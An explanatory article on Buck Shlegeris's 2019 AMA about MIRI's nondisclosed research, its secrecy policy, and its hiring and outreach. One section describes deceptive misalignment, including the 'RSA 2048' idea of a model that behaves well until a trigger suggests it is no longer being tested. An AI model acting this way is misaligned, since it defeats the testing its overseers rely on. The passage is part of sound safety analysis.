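# Buck Shlegeris's November 2019 AMA on working at MIRI and its nondisclosed research

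## MIRI's private research programme and the setting of the AMA

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human artificial intelligence safe. In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, who did research and recruiting there, answered questions from the public in a thread titled *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* ("ask me anything"). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. MIRI kept most of its research private at the time, so the thread is a rare case of an insider explaining at length, with no colleague checking his answers, why he thought the work and the secrecy made sense. Thirteen months later MIRI said its main private project had largely failed.

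### From agent foundations to the 2017 research directions

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which intended to build advanced AI itself. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to MIRI's short account of its history, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what is now called the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it focused on building communities of people who took the risks of misaligned AI seriously, and in 2013 it made research its main focus.

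That research, called agent foundations, is mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner should think and decide. Textbook models usually place the reasoner outside its world, like a chess player who is not on the board. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It would also have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. MIRI's results in this area include logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

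MIRI announced a change of emphasis in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017). Senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, might arrive sooner than they had expected, and they planned to spend the year on new and "very preliminary" lines of safety research. Research on agent foundations continued alongside this work. By December, MIRI (2017) wanted software engineers as well as mathematicians, and hoped to hire about ten research staff in two years. It came close, with eight additions and a ninth due in February 2020, for a research team of 20 (MIRI, 2019). Annual spending rose from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019.

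Soares (2018), a strategy update dated 22 November 2018, is the fullest public description of these 2017 research directions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the update, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. He described the themes of the work but withheld the technical details.

The most ambitious theme was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation, meaning a new basic method for computers to find things that score well on some measure. Current AI relies on gradient descent. A program measures a neural network's error, works out how each of the network's internal numbers affects that error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. The method works on a wide range of tasks, but it produces a mass of numbers that nobody designed and people struggle to interpret. Soares wanted something as broadly applicable as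 gradient descent but much easier to understand and steer. He did not expect it to match existing methods on speed or convenience, and wrote that it would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures any time soon.

This came from a worry about what gradient descent produces. Soares compared it with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. A network that engineers train hard on one goal might likewise end up pursuing a different goal that was correlated with it during training. Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained on.

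MIRI also looked for parts of cognition that people could follow *as cognition*. It hoped to avoid going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to stay in touch with the kind of processing neural networks do, which is spread over many small numerical steps. Another theme was software experiments on alignment problems that Soares judged deeper than any previously put into a computational environment. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language built on mathematical functions and strict types. A type labels the kind of thing a piece of code accepts or returns. Haskell's compiler rejects a program whose pieces do not fit together before anyone runs it, which is useful feedback for people trying to reason exactly about the systems they build.

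An outsider could learn the programme's aims from the update, but very little about its methods. Soares granted that many attempts at new foundations would be shallow or doomed, and said that MIRI's staff thought theirs had a chance. The update gave readers no way to test that belief. The one concrete result he mentioned was a by-product, a solution to an old agent-foundations puzzle about how a reasoner can trust a successor like itself. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

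### Deconfusion

Soares judged the work by "deconfusion" rather than by what its software could do. Deconfusion is MIRI's word for research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example was infinity. At ten, he could ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of the equation. If subtraction works as usual, the result is 8 = 0. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity.

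The solution came in the nineteenth century, largely from Georg Cantor, who compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If you put eight new objects in front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off exactly with the original: the new objects pair with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. In that sense, 8 plus infinity is infinity. Subtraction fails because "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Taking every number off the original list leaves none, but taking off only those above 8 leaves eight.

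Soares had learned such concepts by the age of twenty and was no longer confused. He wrote that he was no Cantor, but that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. MIRI's strategy depended on this. A small group would become less confused about alignment, condense its understanding, and pass it to whoever was about to build AGI. Soares compared this to electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions that James Clerk Maxwell later compressed into a few equations.

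Soares was also still confused about what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system does this. A Go program reasons only about a board, which is one reason nobody fears that it will take over. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits seems to reason about the real world, despite being wrong about much of it, while a chess program does not. Soares could not say what makes the difference, and took this as a sign that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

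The historical cases show clearly what successful deconfusion looks like afterwards, but they are much less useful for recognising it while it is happening. Soares admitted that, for the time being, outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Other mathematicians could at least take up Cantor's ideas and see whether they worked, but MIRI's publication policy largely prevented outsiders from testing its research in this way.

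### The nondisclosure policy

Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because staff expected publication to bring a specific benefit to safety. Most research groups instead publish unless they see a reason not to. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, but there were exceptions. In 2019, MIRI staff and collaborators published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which set out the inner alignment problem. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, kept his own research public by default when he joined MIRI later that year.

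Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.
2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, much as Faraday's notebooks were of less use than Maxwell's equations.
3. The staff would reach important insights sooner if they did research instead of exposition and felt no pressure to justify their hunches to a wide audience.
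4. Insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers could think more freely when they did not have to worry about that.
5. Even where the worry turned out to be silly, the policy moved the checking to a better moment. A researcher could tell colleagues about an idea at once and weigh its dangers only before telling the world.

Most of this list is about speed, but press coverage stressed the danger. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI feared helping others towards an unchecked superintelligence, and called MIRI the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings. Soares offered some evidence for the claim about freer thinking. MIRI had held retreats where everyone knew that nothing discussed would be shared outside, and he and other researchers reported that their brainstorming there ranged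 wider. These were only their impressions of their own thinking, and he did not compare what they produced with and without that confidentiality.

Soares contrasted two pieces of mathematics to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its harmless results and hold back the others. The first, interval arithmetic, calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. For example, if an input is between 2 and 2.25, an interval program can calculate that its square root is between 1.41 and 1.5. This guarantees that rounding errors never exceed what the user has allowed for, but it doesn't make computation faster. In Soares's view, if alignment research leads to insights like this, MIRI should share them as widely as it can, because they make AI safer without making it more powerful.

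Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it cannot classify a picture of a cat and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. Someone judging it by its immediate uses would have missed most of what followed. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that nobody could tell in advance which, since the consequences of a basic insight may take years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

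The argument is in slight tension with the appeal to haste. As Soares noted, if AGI is close, MIRI's ideas have little time to contribute to more powerful systems, so secrecy protects against less. The danger is greater if AGI is far off, but then there is less need to hurry. Soares answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about how long the world had, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if the time was short. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but delay has drawbacks in both cases, as he acknowledged. The later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

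Soares listed five further drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because fewer outsiders would get the chance to work with it. Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as they came. MIRI would receive fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and scholars at other institutions. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Secrecy would also bring social friction and logistical overhead. Soares promised to work to offset the damage to recruitment and was "not presently very worried" about slowing down other people's research. MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) mentioned that donors had raised concerns, including that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

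In the AMA, Shlegeris passed on a statement from his colleague Rob Bensinger that MIRI had "announced nondisclosed-by-default in April 2017". The April 2017 post does not use that phrase and describes a more limited policy. MIRI said it would keep the new exploratory work out of public view "at least through late 2017", with a review in the autumn, to avoid hastening AGI and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of every result. The general rule for most of MIRI's research appears in the November 2018 update, where Soares described it as a recent decision. Bensinger used the earlier date to point out that donations had risen in 2017 after the announcement, though he allowed that the cryptocurrency boom might be the cause. Donors in 2017 had heard only of a limited and apparently temporary measure, so the increase is weak evidence of how they would respond to the permanent one.

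### The AMA

Shlegeris announced the AMA on Friday 15 November 2019 and set aside Tuesday 19 November to answer questions. Bensinger reposted the announcement the same day on LessWrong, a related forum where MIRI had many readers (*EA Forum AMA*, 2019). The thread grew to 228 comments, many of them from other people, who argued at length about decision theory, mostly without him.

Shlegeris said that he was speaking for himself and not for MIRI, that he would generally not show his answers to colleagues first, and that readers should treat the AMA as "relatively candid and informal". He warned that he could not answer many questions about the private research, but invited people to ask anyway and took responsibility for deciding what to answer. When someone asked whether he would mark the questions he was skipping because of secrecy, he replied that he did not expect there to be any. He said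 he stopped answering because he ran out of time, which may be the only reason some questions have no answer.

Shlegeris was a software engineer before he joined MIRI. He began helping with recruiting in late 2017, and MIRI (2018) announced him as full-time research staff in September 2018. By the time of the AMA, he split his time about equally between technical work, mostly on the private research, and recruitment and outreach. He interviewed most of the candidates for engineering jobs and handled admissions to AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), workshops where MIRI met many potential recruits.

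Shlegeris knew the private work at first hand, but he also had an interest in promoting it, since half of his job was to bring people into it. He wrote that he had joined without a strong "inside view" of why MIRI's research made sense, meaning a judgement based on understanding the arguments himself rather than trusting other people's judgement. He joined because he thought highly of Soares and Yudkowsky and felt that his experience in functional programming, the style of programming that Haskell uses, suited MIRI better than other employers.

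MIRI's yearly fundraiser opened 13 days after the date Shlegeris had set for his answers. It ran from 2 to 31 December with a goal of $1 million, according to the notice MIRI (2019) posted on the same forum. Shlegeris's opening post did not mention the fundraiser, but MIRI later listed the thread in its appeal among its recent public writing and cited him on its flat management structure. In a progress report included in the appeal, Soares wrote that the new research had gone more slowly in 2019 than he expected. He still felt less confused each week than the week before, but he had hoped to have more exciting results by then.

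## What Shlegeris said about the research and its secrecy

### The case for a clearer theory

When a reader asked about the general motivation behind MIRI's approach, Shlegeris predicted that if developers carried on with ordinary machine learning, they would probably end up with meta-learning, where training produces a system that itself learns how to handle new tasks. Nobody would be able to interpret such systems, so nobody would be able to fix their inner alignment. When the systems began to improve themselves radically, their goals would shift by accident. He compared this to trying to make a physicist by giving a ten-year-old mind-altering drugs and the ability to do surgery on their own brain. He did not think that transparency tools, robustness work or adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail) could fix the problem. He wrote that the only hope was "a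 much clearer picture of what we're doing" when building powerful AI.

Someone replied that this showed the need for a different approach but didn't describe one or explain why it could work. They asked whether Shlegeris thought many alternatives were about equally promising, or whether he could see an attractive case for one or two of them, such as MIRI's work on agent foundations, even if that case was hard to put into words. He did not answer.

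The objection is a good one. If every step of the forecast is right, the world needs some alternative to ordinary machine learning, and MIRI's is one candidate. But Shlegeris gave no reason to think that the new foundations MIRI was looking for exist, or that its team could find them in time. He could not describe the private methods, which partly explains why he gave none. He could still have defended the work on agent foundations, much of which was public.

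Doubts about the programme itself had appeared a year earlier. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) had linked to Soares's update on LessWrong, where a reader called Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. Steiner argued that any program that recognises cats will be complicated, and that no choice of model seems likely to change this. Steiner suggested that such a program could perhaps be built from reusable units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. MIRI needed a system like this, as complicated as its task requires but made of parts that people can still follow.

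### A second answer, built from ordinary tools

Elsewhere in the thread Shlegeris sounded much less gloomy about existing methods. He was listing ideas that he thought too few people knew, none of them his own. He again expected meta-learning systems to be powerful, and he worried about deceptive misalignment, where a system with the wrong goal behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will protect its goal. This time he wrote that some combination of adversarial training and transparency techniques could solve the problem. He named four components:

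1. Restrictions on which machine-learning techniques developers use.
2. Regularisation, meaning an extra pressure during training that pushes the network towards a form people can understand.
3. Interpretability techniques, which are tools for working out what a trained network is doing from its internal numbers.
4. An adversarial set-up, in which developers use the system itself to find out whether any question would make it behave unacceptably.

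The stronger one component is, the weaker the others can be. If regularisation produces a network that keeps each concept in its own place, a fairly crude interpretability tool might be enough to find a dangerous plan, whereas finding one in a tangled network would take a much better tool. Likewise, developers with a powerful and reliable adversarial set-up can be less strict about which techniques they use.

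Shlegeris thought an adversarial set-up could catch a system that had learned the wrong goal and was not hiding it. He did not think it could catch a deceptive one without very good interpretability, and he gave "the RSA 2048 problem" as the reason. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody had managed to find. A deceptive system could behave perfectly until someone shows it the two primes, then take them as proof that time has passed and it is no longer being tested. Its developers do not know the primes, so they cannot include the trigger in any test and would have to find the plan by looking inside the network.

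The first component on the list largely reconciles the two answers, which seem to conflict because one rules out the tools that the other recommends. His gloomy forecast was about "business-as-usual" machine learning, and developers who accept tight restrictions on their techniques are not doing that. MIRI's research then looks like an attempt to make that component extremely strong, by replacing gradient descent with something people understand, so that less depends on the other three. He also offered the sketch mainly as an example of how experienced researchers divide up the problem, and did not claim that anyone could build the parts to the required strength.

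"The only hope" is still too strong. If the components do trade off, a breakthrough in interpretability could achieve much of what MIRI wanted from new foundations. In a third answer, Shlegeris allowed that developers might align AI built with existing methods, perhaps by spending an extra billion dollars on human feedback. Someone who believes this can reasonably back MIRI's approach, but should expect other approaches to work in some cases too.

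### Why he joined

When a reader asked why his future self might think his current work was a big mistake, Shlegeris said he was making large bets that alignment would be really important within a couple of decades and that MIRI's approaches were the ones to work on. He said he sometimes thought he should stop worrying and do as much as he could, since he was well suited to helping MIRI and could not settle his doubts quickly. At other times he thought perhaps he should spend more time working out whether to do something else. He found the arguments for gradual AI progress persuasive when he talked to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and the arguments for sudden progress somewhat persuasive when he talked to people at MIRI.

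In 2017 MIRI offered Shlegeris an internship, which would have meant leaving Triplebyte, a start-up where he was the first engineer. He stayed, but left some months later to study machine learning. He also tried to judge MIRI's research directions from what people had written online, and by his own account "did a pretty bad job" of this. A commenter asked what he should have done instead, but got no reply. MIRI then offered him a full-time job, and Christiano offered him a month's trial at OpenAI. He took the trial first, partly to learn how people there thought about safety. He learned a lot but was not great at the work, and OpenAI told him to study more machine learning and reapply if he wanted to. He then accepted MIRI's offer, still without a strong inside view of the research.

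Shlegeris decided to join MIRI largely because he trusted the people who led the programme. This is an ordinary way to choose an employer, and he was unusually frank about it. But anyone who treats his decision as further evidence for the research is partly counting those leaders' judgement twice. What he learned at MIRI could have given him independent reasons to support the research, but he could not share them.

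### The argument about lost criticism

One questioner asked whether secrecy would make MIRI's research worse by cutting off outside criticism. Shlegeris worried very little about losing critics who would not have engaged deeply. He cited Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had published detailed reasoning for nearly a decade. Karnofsky had written that he could hardly think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had changed his organisation's views, and that the valuable criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely.

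Shlegeris said that talking to informed dissenters such as Christiano often changed the minds of individual researchers, including his own, but had not changed MIRI's strategy much. He also thought outside criticism was less useful in a field without settled standards, such as alignment, where researchers have not had as long as physicists to learn which kinds of argument go wrong. He suggested that alignment researchers with different intuitions may do best to work separately for a while, in the hope that some of them make progress that persuades the rest. If MIRI was onto something, he thought, it should pursue it wholeheartedly.

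Shlegeris acknowledged two drawbacks. He thought the more serious one was that MIRI had become more careful about sharing its work with highly engaged outsiders. For example, it now had less access to the ideas of Christiano, who had made significant contributions to its research. MIRI was also engaging less with critics, which probably raised the chance "that we're barking completely up the wrong tree", though he thought the gamble was worth taking.

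The appeal to Karnofsky is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky's organisation had published its reasoning for years and could see how people responded, while MIRI, by Shlegeris's own account, had put much less effort into explaining itself. Karnofsky's best critics also knew the work well because they could read it. Secrecy leaves casual critics as ignorant as before and makes it harder for anyone to become an expert critic. Even casual critics had been useful to Shlegeris, who mentioned in passing that people who were not very engaged had changed his mind too.

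The claim about MIRI's strategy has a different weakness. Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation ignores its critics because they are wrong or because it listens badly. Shlegeris wondered whether the reason was that MIRI was "totally confused about how to think about all of this", and did not expect that to change soon. Another commenter estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and maybe more than 100, arguing over their research agendas, and could state each other's views fairly well on many points. That is evidence against the idea that MIRI simply listens badly. It also suggests that both sides had run out of arguments and needed to see results, which MIRI's secrecy withholds.

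His point about standards supports separate work better than it supports private work. In a comment on Bensinger's post, John Maxwell had described a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the spacecraft follows the majority when the programs disagree. Maxwell thought independent safety teams might catch one another's fatal flaws in a similar way. But the method depends on comparing the programs at the end. Alignment groups could work separately for years and still publish as they went, and researchers who never see one another's work will be slow to develop standards for judging it.

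Outside criticism is more valuable the more likely it is that MIRI is on the wrong track, that critics would notice, that MIRI would listen, and that it has something better to do with the time it would save. If any of these is very unlikely, criticism is worth little. Shlegeris argued mainly that MIRI would not listen, which is the one factor MIRI could have changed by itself. In his conclusion about going for it wholeheartedly, he also considered only the case where MIRI is right. Criticism would help most if MIRI were wrong, by freeing its staff and money for something else.

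### Decision theory as a test

MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was public, so academics in the field could judge it. Shlegeris wrote that MIRI seemed to gain very little from the academic field and that the field's criticisms didn't persuade him, though he thought one philosopher's complaint about neglected literature was probably fair.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box containing $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can no longer change what is in them, while under MIRI's functional decision theory you should take only the closed box, because people who reason this way end up richer.

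A commenter posting as bmg, who was sympathetic to the causal theory, argued that academic philosophers mostly ask what makes a choice rational, while MIRI asks what kind of reasoning succeeds. On this view, someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes can still want to build an AI that takes one, because building that AI has better effects. Bensinger replied that MIRI cared about the philosophers' question too, and that it counts against a theory if its own followers should want to abandon it. Neither persuaded the other, but another participant thought the distinction might be at the core of the disagreement.

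The philosopher William MacAskill had drawn much the same distinction in a published critique. Outsiders had therefore helped clarify the question in public because they could read the paper. This was a modest gain, since MIRI didn't change its position, but outsiders couldn't do the same for the private research.

### What outsiders lost

Shlegeris weighed what MIRI would lose by working in private. A year earlier, readers discussing the policy under Bensinger's post had thought more about its effects on people outside MIRI. Ben Pace found the policy sensible for research, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of working alone had given him confidence in his own judgement. Pace thought it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field, but accepted it because MIRI was concentrating on research. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI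 systems with limited effects on the world, expected to be frustrated if the work duplicated what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson said that people who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now to find out whether they were capable of it, and would arrive having already thought along the right lines. Hobson suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident that they were safe.

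A commenter in the AMA added that newcomers to AI safety are relatively impartial judges of whose intuitions make sense, so public disagreement helps them decide where to work. This is a good reason for public argument even if no established researcher changes sides. Shlegeris conceded that the field had too little of it. He wrote that plenty of researchers had short documents explaining why their approach was good, but basically nobody had a long one that thoroughly addressed the criticisms. Some groups also relied on arguments they were reluctant to share. He and a researcher from another organisation had recently found that they each knew things from their jobs that they couldn't tell the other. One of them compared the two to people on ice who had pushed away from each other and could no longer correct their course. Shlegeris found this "kind of concerning", but thought that fields should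 sometimes split for a while, and that groups might come back in five years with clearer ideas.

MIRI had also left part of its strategy unpublished. A reader pointed out that in 2017 MIRI had promised to explain what an adequate AGI project would need. Bensinger replied that the organisation had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing, and that he expected no big posts on the subject in the next six months. He did explain some of the criteria, such as "trustworthy command", which meant that everyone in charge understands the danger and that non-technical leaders will not object if the technical ones need to delete the code.

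Outsiders therefore had to judge MIRI's private research by general impressions. In a dispute about another research group, whose work he called "crank philosophy", Shlegeris agreed that MIRI also looked "kind of crankish from the outside" and that this should make people more sceptical at first. In its favour, he said, MIRI had been thinking about AI safety since the early 2000s, and many smart people had since come to agree that the problem was real. But he added that it was not obvious why this should make anyone trust MIRI's judgement about which research was promising. Michael Johnson, the head of the other group, complained that Shlegeris was judging by appearances and asked him to criticise the group's actual claims.

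### Donors

Donors were in this position too, and Shlegeris had expected more of them to leave. He said it was unclear whether the policy had affected funding. More money might not have bought much more research anyway. When someone asked how much progress MIRI would make if it spent all its savings in one year, he guessed less than two normal years' worth.

Another reader asked him to compare a donation to MIRI with one to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects that might improve the long-run future. Shlegeris looked through two recent rounds of its grants, leaving out those to MIRI and two similar organisations, and sorted the rest by how good they seemed next to MIRI. About 40% looked mediocre, at half of MIRI's value. Another 40% were about as good as MIRI, 7% were three times as good, and 3% he wished the fund had not made, which he scored at minus one.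 He then added them up:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.07 × 3 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.78

Shlegeris concluded that the fund was "78% as good as MIRI". But his shares add up to only 90%, so the figure is right only if the remaining 10% of the grants are worth nothing. If they are as good on average as the others, the answer is 0.78 ÷ 0.9, or about 87%. He told readers to take his answer with a grain of salt, and the inputs are too rough for the second digit to mean much. The more important limitation for a donor is that he rated the fund's grants only relative to MIRI, his own employer. The result would be the same however much or little MIRI's private research was worth.

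## What he said about hiring, outreach and careers

Shlegeris spent half his time recruiting people for research he could not describe to them. His answers were more specific about hiring than about the research. One reader questioned him about a forecast he had made a year earlier.

### From first contact to an offer

In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post in which Shlegeris urged every effective altruist software engineer who could imagine wanting to work at MIRI to apply. Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic who needed a job, saw the post and applied. In early 2020 he described what happened in *AIRCS Workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*.

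The applicant started with a programming quiz from Triplebyte, Shlegeris's former employer, and found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with Shlegeris. In the first, he talked about his background and his interest in MIRI. He had only skimmed MIRI's writing and was not convinced that AI was a serious risk, so he thought his application was over, but Shlegeris continued the process. The second call was a technical interview with a short programming exercise. Shlegeris then gave him a two-day programming task and invited him to an AIRCS workshop in California. MIRI paid him more for two hours of the task than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

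MIRI ran the AIRCS workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The workshops were free and lasted four and a half days. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member, said in a comment under Arthur's post that there had been about nine a year since February 2018, and that recent ones had around 15 participants. According to Soares, only people whom Shlegeris judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar" could come. Participants discussed AI risk in small groups, practised CFAR's techniques on their own problems, and did an exercise called circling, in which a group tries to put its feelings into words. In one session, Shlegeris presented an argument comparing the world's computing power with the amount needed to simulate a brain, or even all of evolution, and asked participants what was wrong with it.

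Arthur enjoyed much of this but found it hard to be both a participant and a candidate. The exercises required a real personal problem, and his biggest was that he had no job. The person helping him with it might also have a say in whether MIRI hired him. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further for now.

Shlegeris answered the post point by point. He thought Arthur had misunderstood several things people said, but agreed that the workshop had settled the decision and that the double role was awkward. Before the workshop, he had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to join MIRI straight away, but invited him as a gamble because he was smart and a good programmer. Arthur replied that he would have liked to know this before going.

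Candidates who did well usually went on to an internship or a trial. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each, and had made formal offers to two of them by May 2019, according to its review of the year (MIRI 2019). Anyone hired for the private research had to live in Berkeley.

The workshops took MIRI a lot of effort for each person it hired. By the time of the review, one participant from the eight 2018 workshops had joined full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. If those workshops were also about the size Salamon gave, MIRI had hired one person full-time out of roughly 120. That ratio understates the benefit, since some of the ten may have joined later and several other participants went to work for other safety organisations. MIRI held eight more workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.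 Shlegeris said he could imagine working on them full-time, but that running many more would require new staff because Salamon led them all.

### The missed forecast

In November 2018 Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. In the AMA, a reader who could find only two hires, Edward Kmett and James Payor, asked what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired around five, some of whom it had not yet announced, so he was "off by a factor of two".

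MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff of all kinds, including mathematicians, over 2018 and 2019. In November 2018, with two hired, it still called this "doable (though ambitious)" (MIRI, 2018). By May 2019 it had hired three and thought it would most likely finish with six to eight. It finished with eight, according to its December fundraising post (MIRI, 2019).

By these figures, Shlegeris's forecast looks bolder than he admitted. When he made it, MIRI needed eight more people of any kind to reach a target it already considered ambitious, yet he expected it to add ten engineers alone in about the same time.

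He gave several reasons for the shortfall:

- He had come to think that MIRI should be pickier about technical ability, because in its work a small difference in competence makes a large difference in output.
- MIRI's Haskell code relied on unusual abstractions, which help programmers who understand them and hinder those who learn them slowly.
- MIRI had few managers. Engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on, so they needed to understand the whole project and how their part fitted in. With more managers, MIRI might have been able to hire people who were excellent in other ways.
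- Offers came slowly. MIRI liked to get to know people first, and increasingly gave them a trial or an internship before a permanent job.
- He had become more selective about whether a person would do well in such a self-directed place.

The first three go against something MIRI had said when it described the new research. Soares had written that excellent engineers "from a variety of backgrounds" could now contribute efficiently, whereas MIRI had previously needed a rare type of mathematician. He wanted people with the ability of a very good Google programmer but did not require research experience. A year later, Shlegeris described a job that relatively few good engineers could do.

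He did not mention secrecy, and most of his reasons have little to do with it. An open research group that wrote difficult Haskell and had few managers would have the same trouble. Secrecy does help explain the slow offers, since it made candidates harder to assess, as Soares had warned. For its public research on agent foundations, MIRI mostly hired people it already knew from online forums, visits and summer programmes, where it could watch them work on the problems. Nobody outside could work on the private problems, so MIRI needed workshops and trials to learn the same things about an engineer. Secrecy also made the lack of managers worse, because newcomers could not start learning how the project fitted together until they arrived.

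Publishing more would not necessarily have made hiring fast. MIRI was filling its agent foundations jobs "at a much slower pace" than its engineering jobs, even though the agent foundations jobs had a more public route into them. Shlegeris guessed that it had become somewhat harder for mathematicians to join since 2013, partly because MIRI had moved some of its managers' time to the new research.

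Secrecy also affected what candidates could learn about the job. After five days with MIRI's staff, Arthur still had no idea what he would do there if they hired him. He never asked directly because he thought it would be in bad taste by then, so his experience is weak evidence about what MIRI would have told him. Candidates could also wait a long time for an answer. A software engineer who applied in February 2020 reported in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* that MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did.

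### The retraining programme

Shlegeris also ran the AI Safety Retraining Program, which paid people to study machine learning for about three months so they could move into safety work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for it in 2018, and MIRI spent $54,000 of this on the first two grants.

By the time of the AMA, three people had received grants, all of whom Shlegeris had met while recruiting. Two had finished, and both had reproduced several published results in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to work on safety at some point. According to MIRI's review, one of its first two grantees, Carroll Wainwright, had become a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

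Two people are too few to show whether the programme worked, especially since Shlegeris had picked them because they already looked promising. He wanted people who were mostly sure they would work on safety, or who doubted the case for it but would spend a few months seriously considering the arguments. He didn't want people who simply liked machine learning and might take a safety job if they found the topic interesting.

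MIRI's private work most needed functional programmers, but the programme taught grantees the kind of machine learning that OpenAI's safety team used. Shlegeris recommended it to engineers who wanted to try for jobs on teams like that. MIRI was therefore helping to train people for an approach that Shlegeris, in his more pessimistic answers, expected to fail.

### Advice to engineers

When a reader asked how talented software engineers could do the most good, Shlegeris gave two strategies, one of which was to become an exceptional engineer. He thought some jobs in AI safety reward extra skill almost without limit. He described a friend who knew about graphics, cryptography, machine learning and biology, among other subjects, and could therefore notice when a problem in one field had a better solution in another. He suggested writing many kinds of programs from scratch, working with good programmers,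 and following one's own interests, particularly as an undergraduate.

He gave an example from his own work on a program that searches for good ways to store data. He had to work out how fast a combination of two data structures is when both hold the same information. A program can read from whichever is faster for a given query, but it has to write to both, so a write takes as long as it does in the slower one. He said this seemed obvious only after he had found the right question. This is a small example of what MIRI calls deconfusion, and a more practical one than Soares's example of infinity.

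The other strategy was to become useful to small EA organisations. Shlegeris gave several reasons why they don't just hire engineers from outside the movement. Many engineers avoid small, unusual organisations that may soon close, or don't want to do whatever needs doing that week. Managers may also find it harder to trust outsiders with work that is difficult to supervise. An engineer in the movement can try to become the kind of employee these organisations lack by taking jobs that involve more than programming, working independently, and taking time off to learn something that may not lead to a job.

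Above all, he recommended being flexible. He thought people who could usually leave their current job for an EA one within two months were much more likely to end up in very valuable jobs, and that moving this quickly required savings and few commitments. He also wanted people to think hard about their options rather than consider EA work out of a sense of obligation. When he met someone who was flexible in both ways, he expected them to have about twice as much impact.

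The figure is a recruiter's impression, and recruiters like candidates who can start soon. MIRI was asking for more flexibility than it offered, since an engineer who stayed available at two months' notice and kept some savings might still have to go through a workshop, a trial and a long wait before MIRI decided.

His most specific suggestion was that it might be worth taking a Haskell job for a few years, in case the engineer became really good and MIRI then wanted to hire them. He said that knowing Haskell was "pretty helpful" for joining MIRI, as was knowing some dependent type theory, which lets programmers write very precise types, such as a list of exactly five numbers. MIRI also hired people who knew no Haskell. One of his colleagues had worked in Haskell before joining and found the experience very useful. Shlegeris felt "slightly awkward" about this advice because it prepared people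 for a single opportunity, and he asked anyone considering it to email him first.

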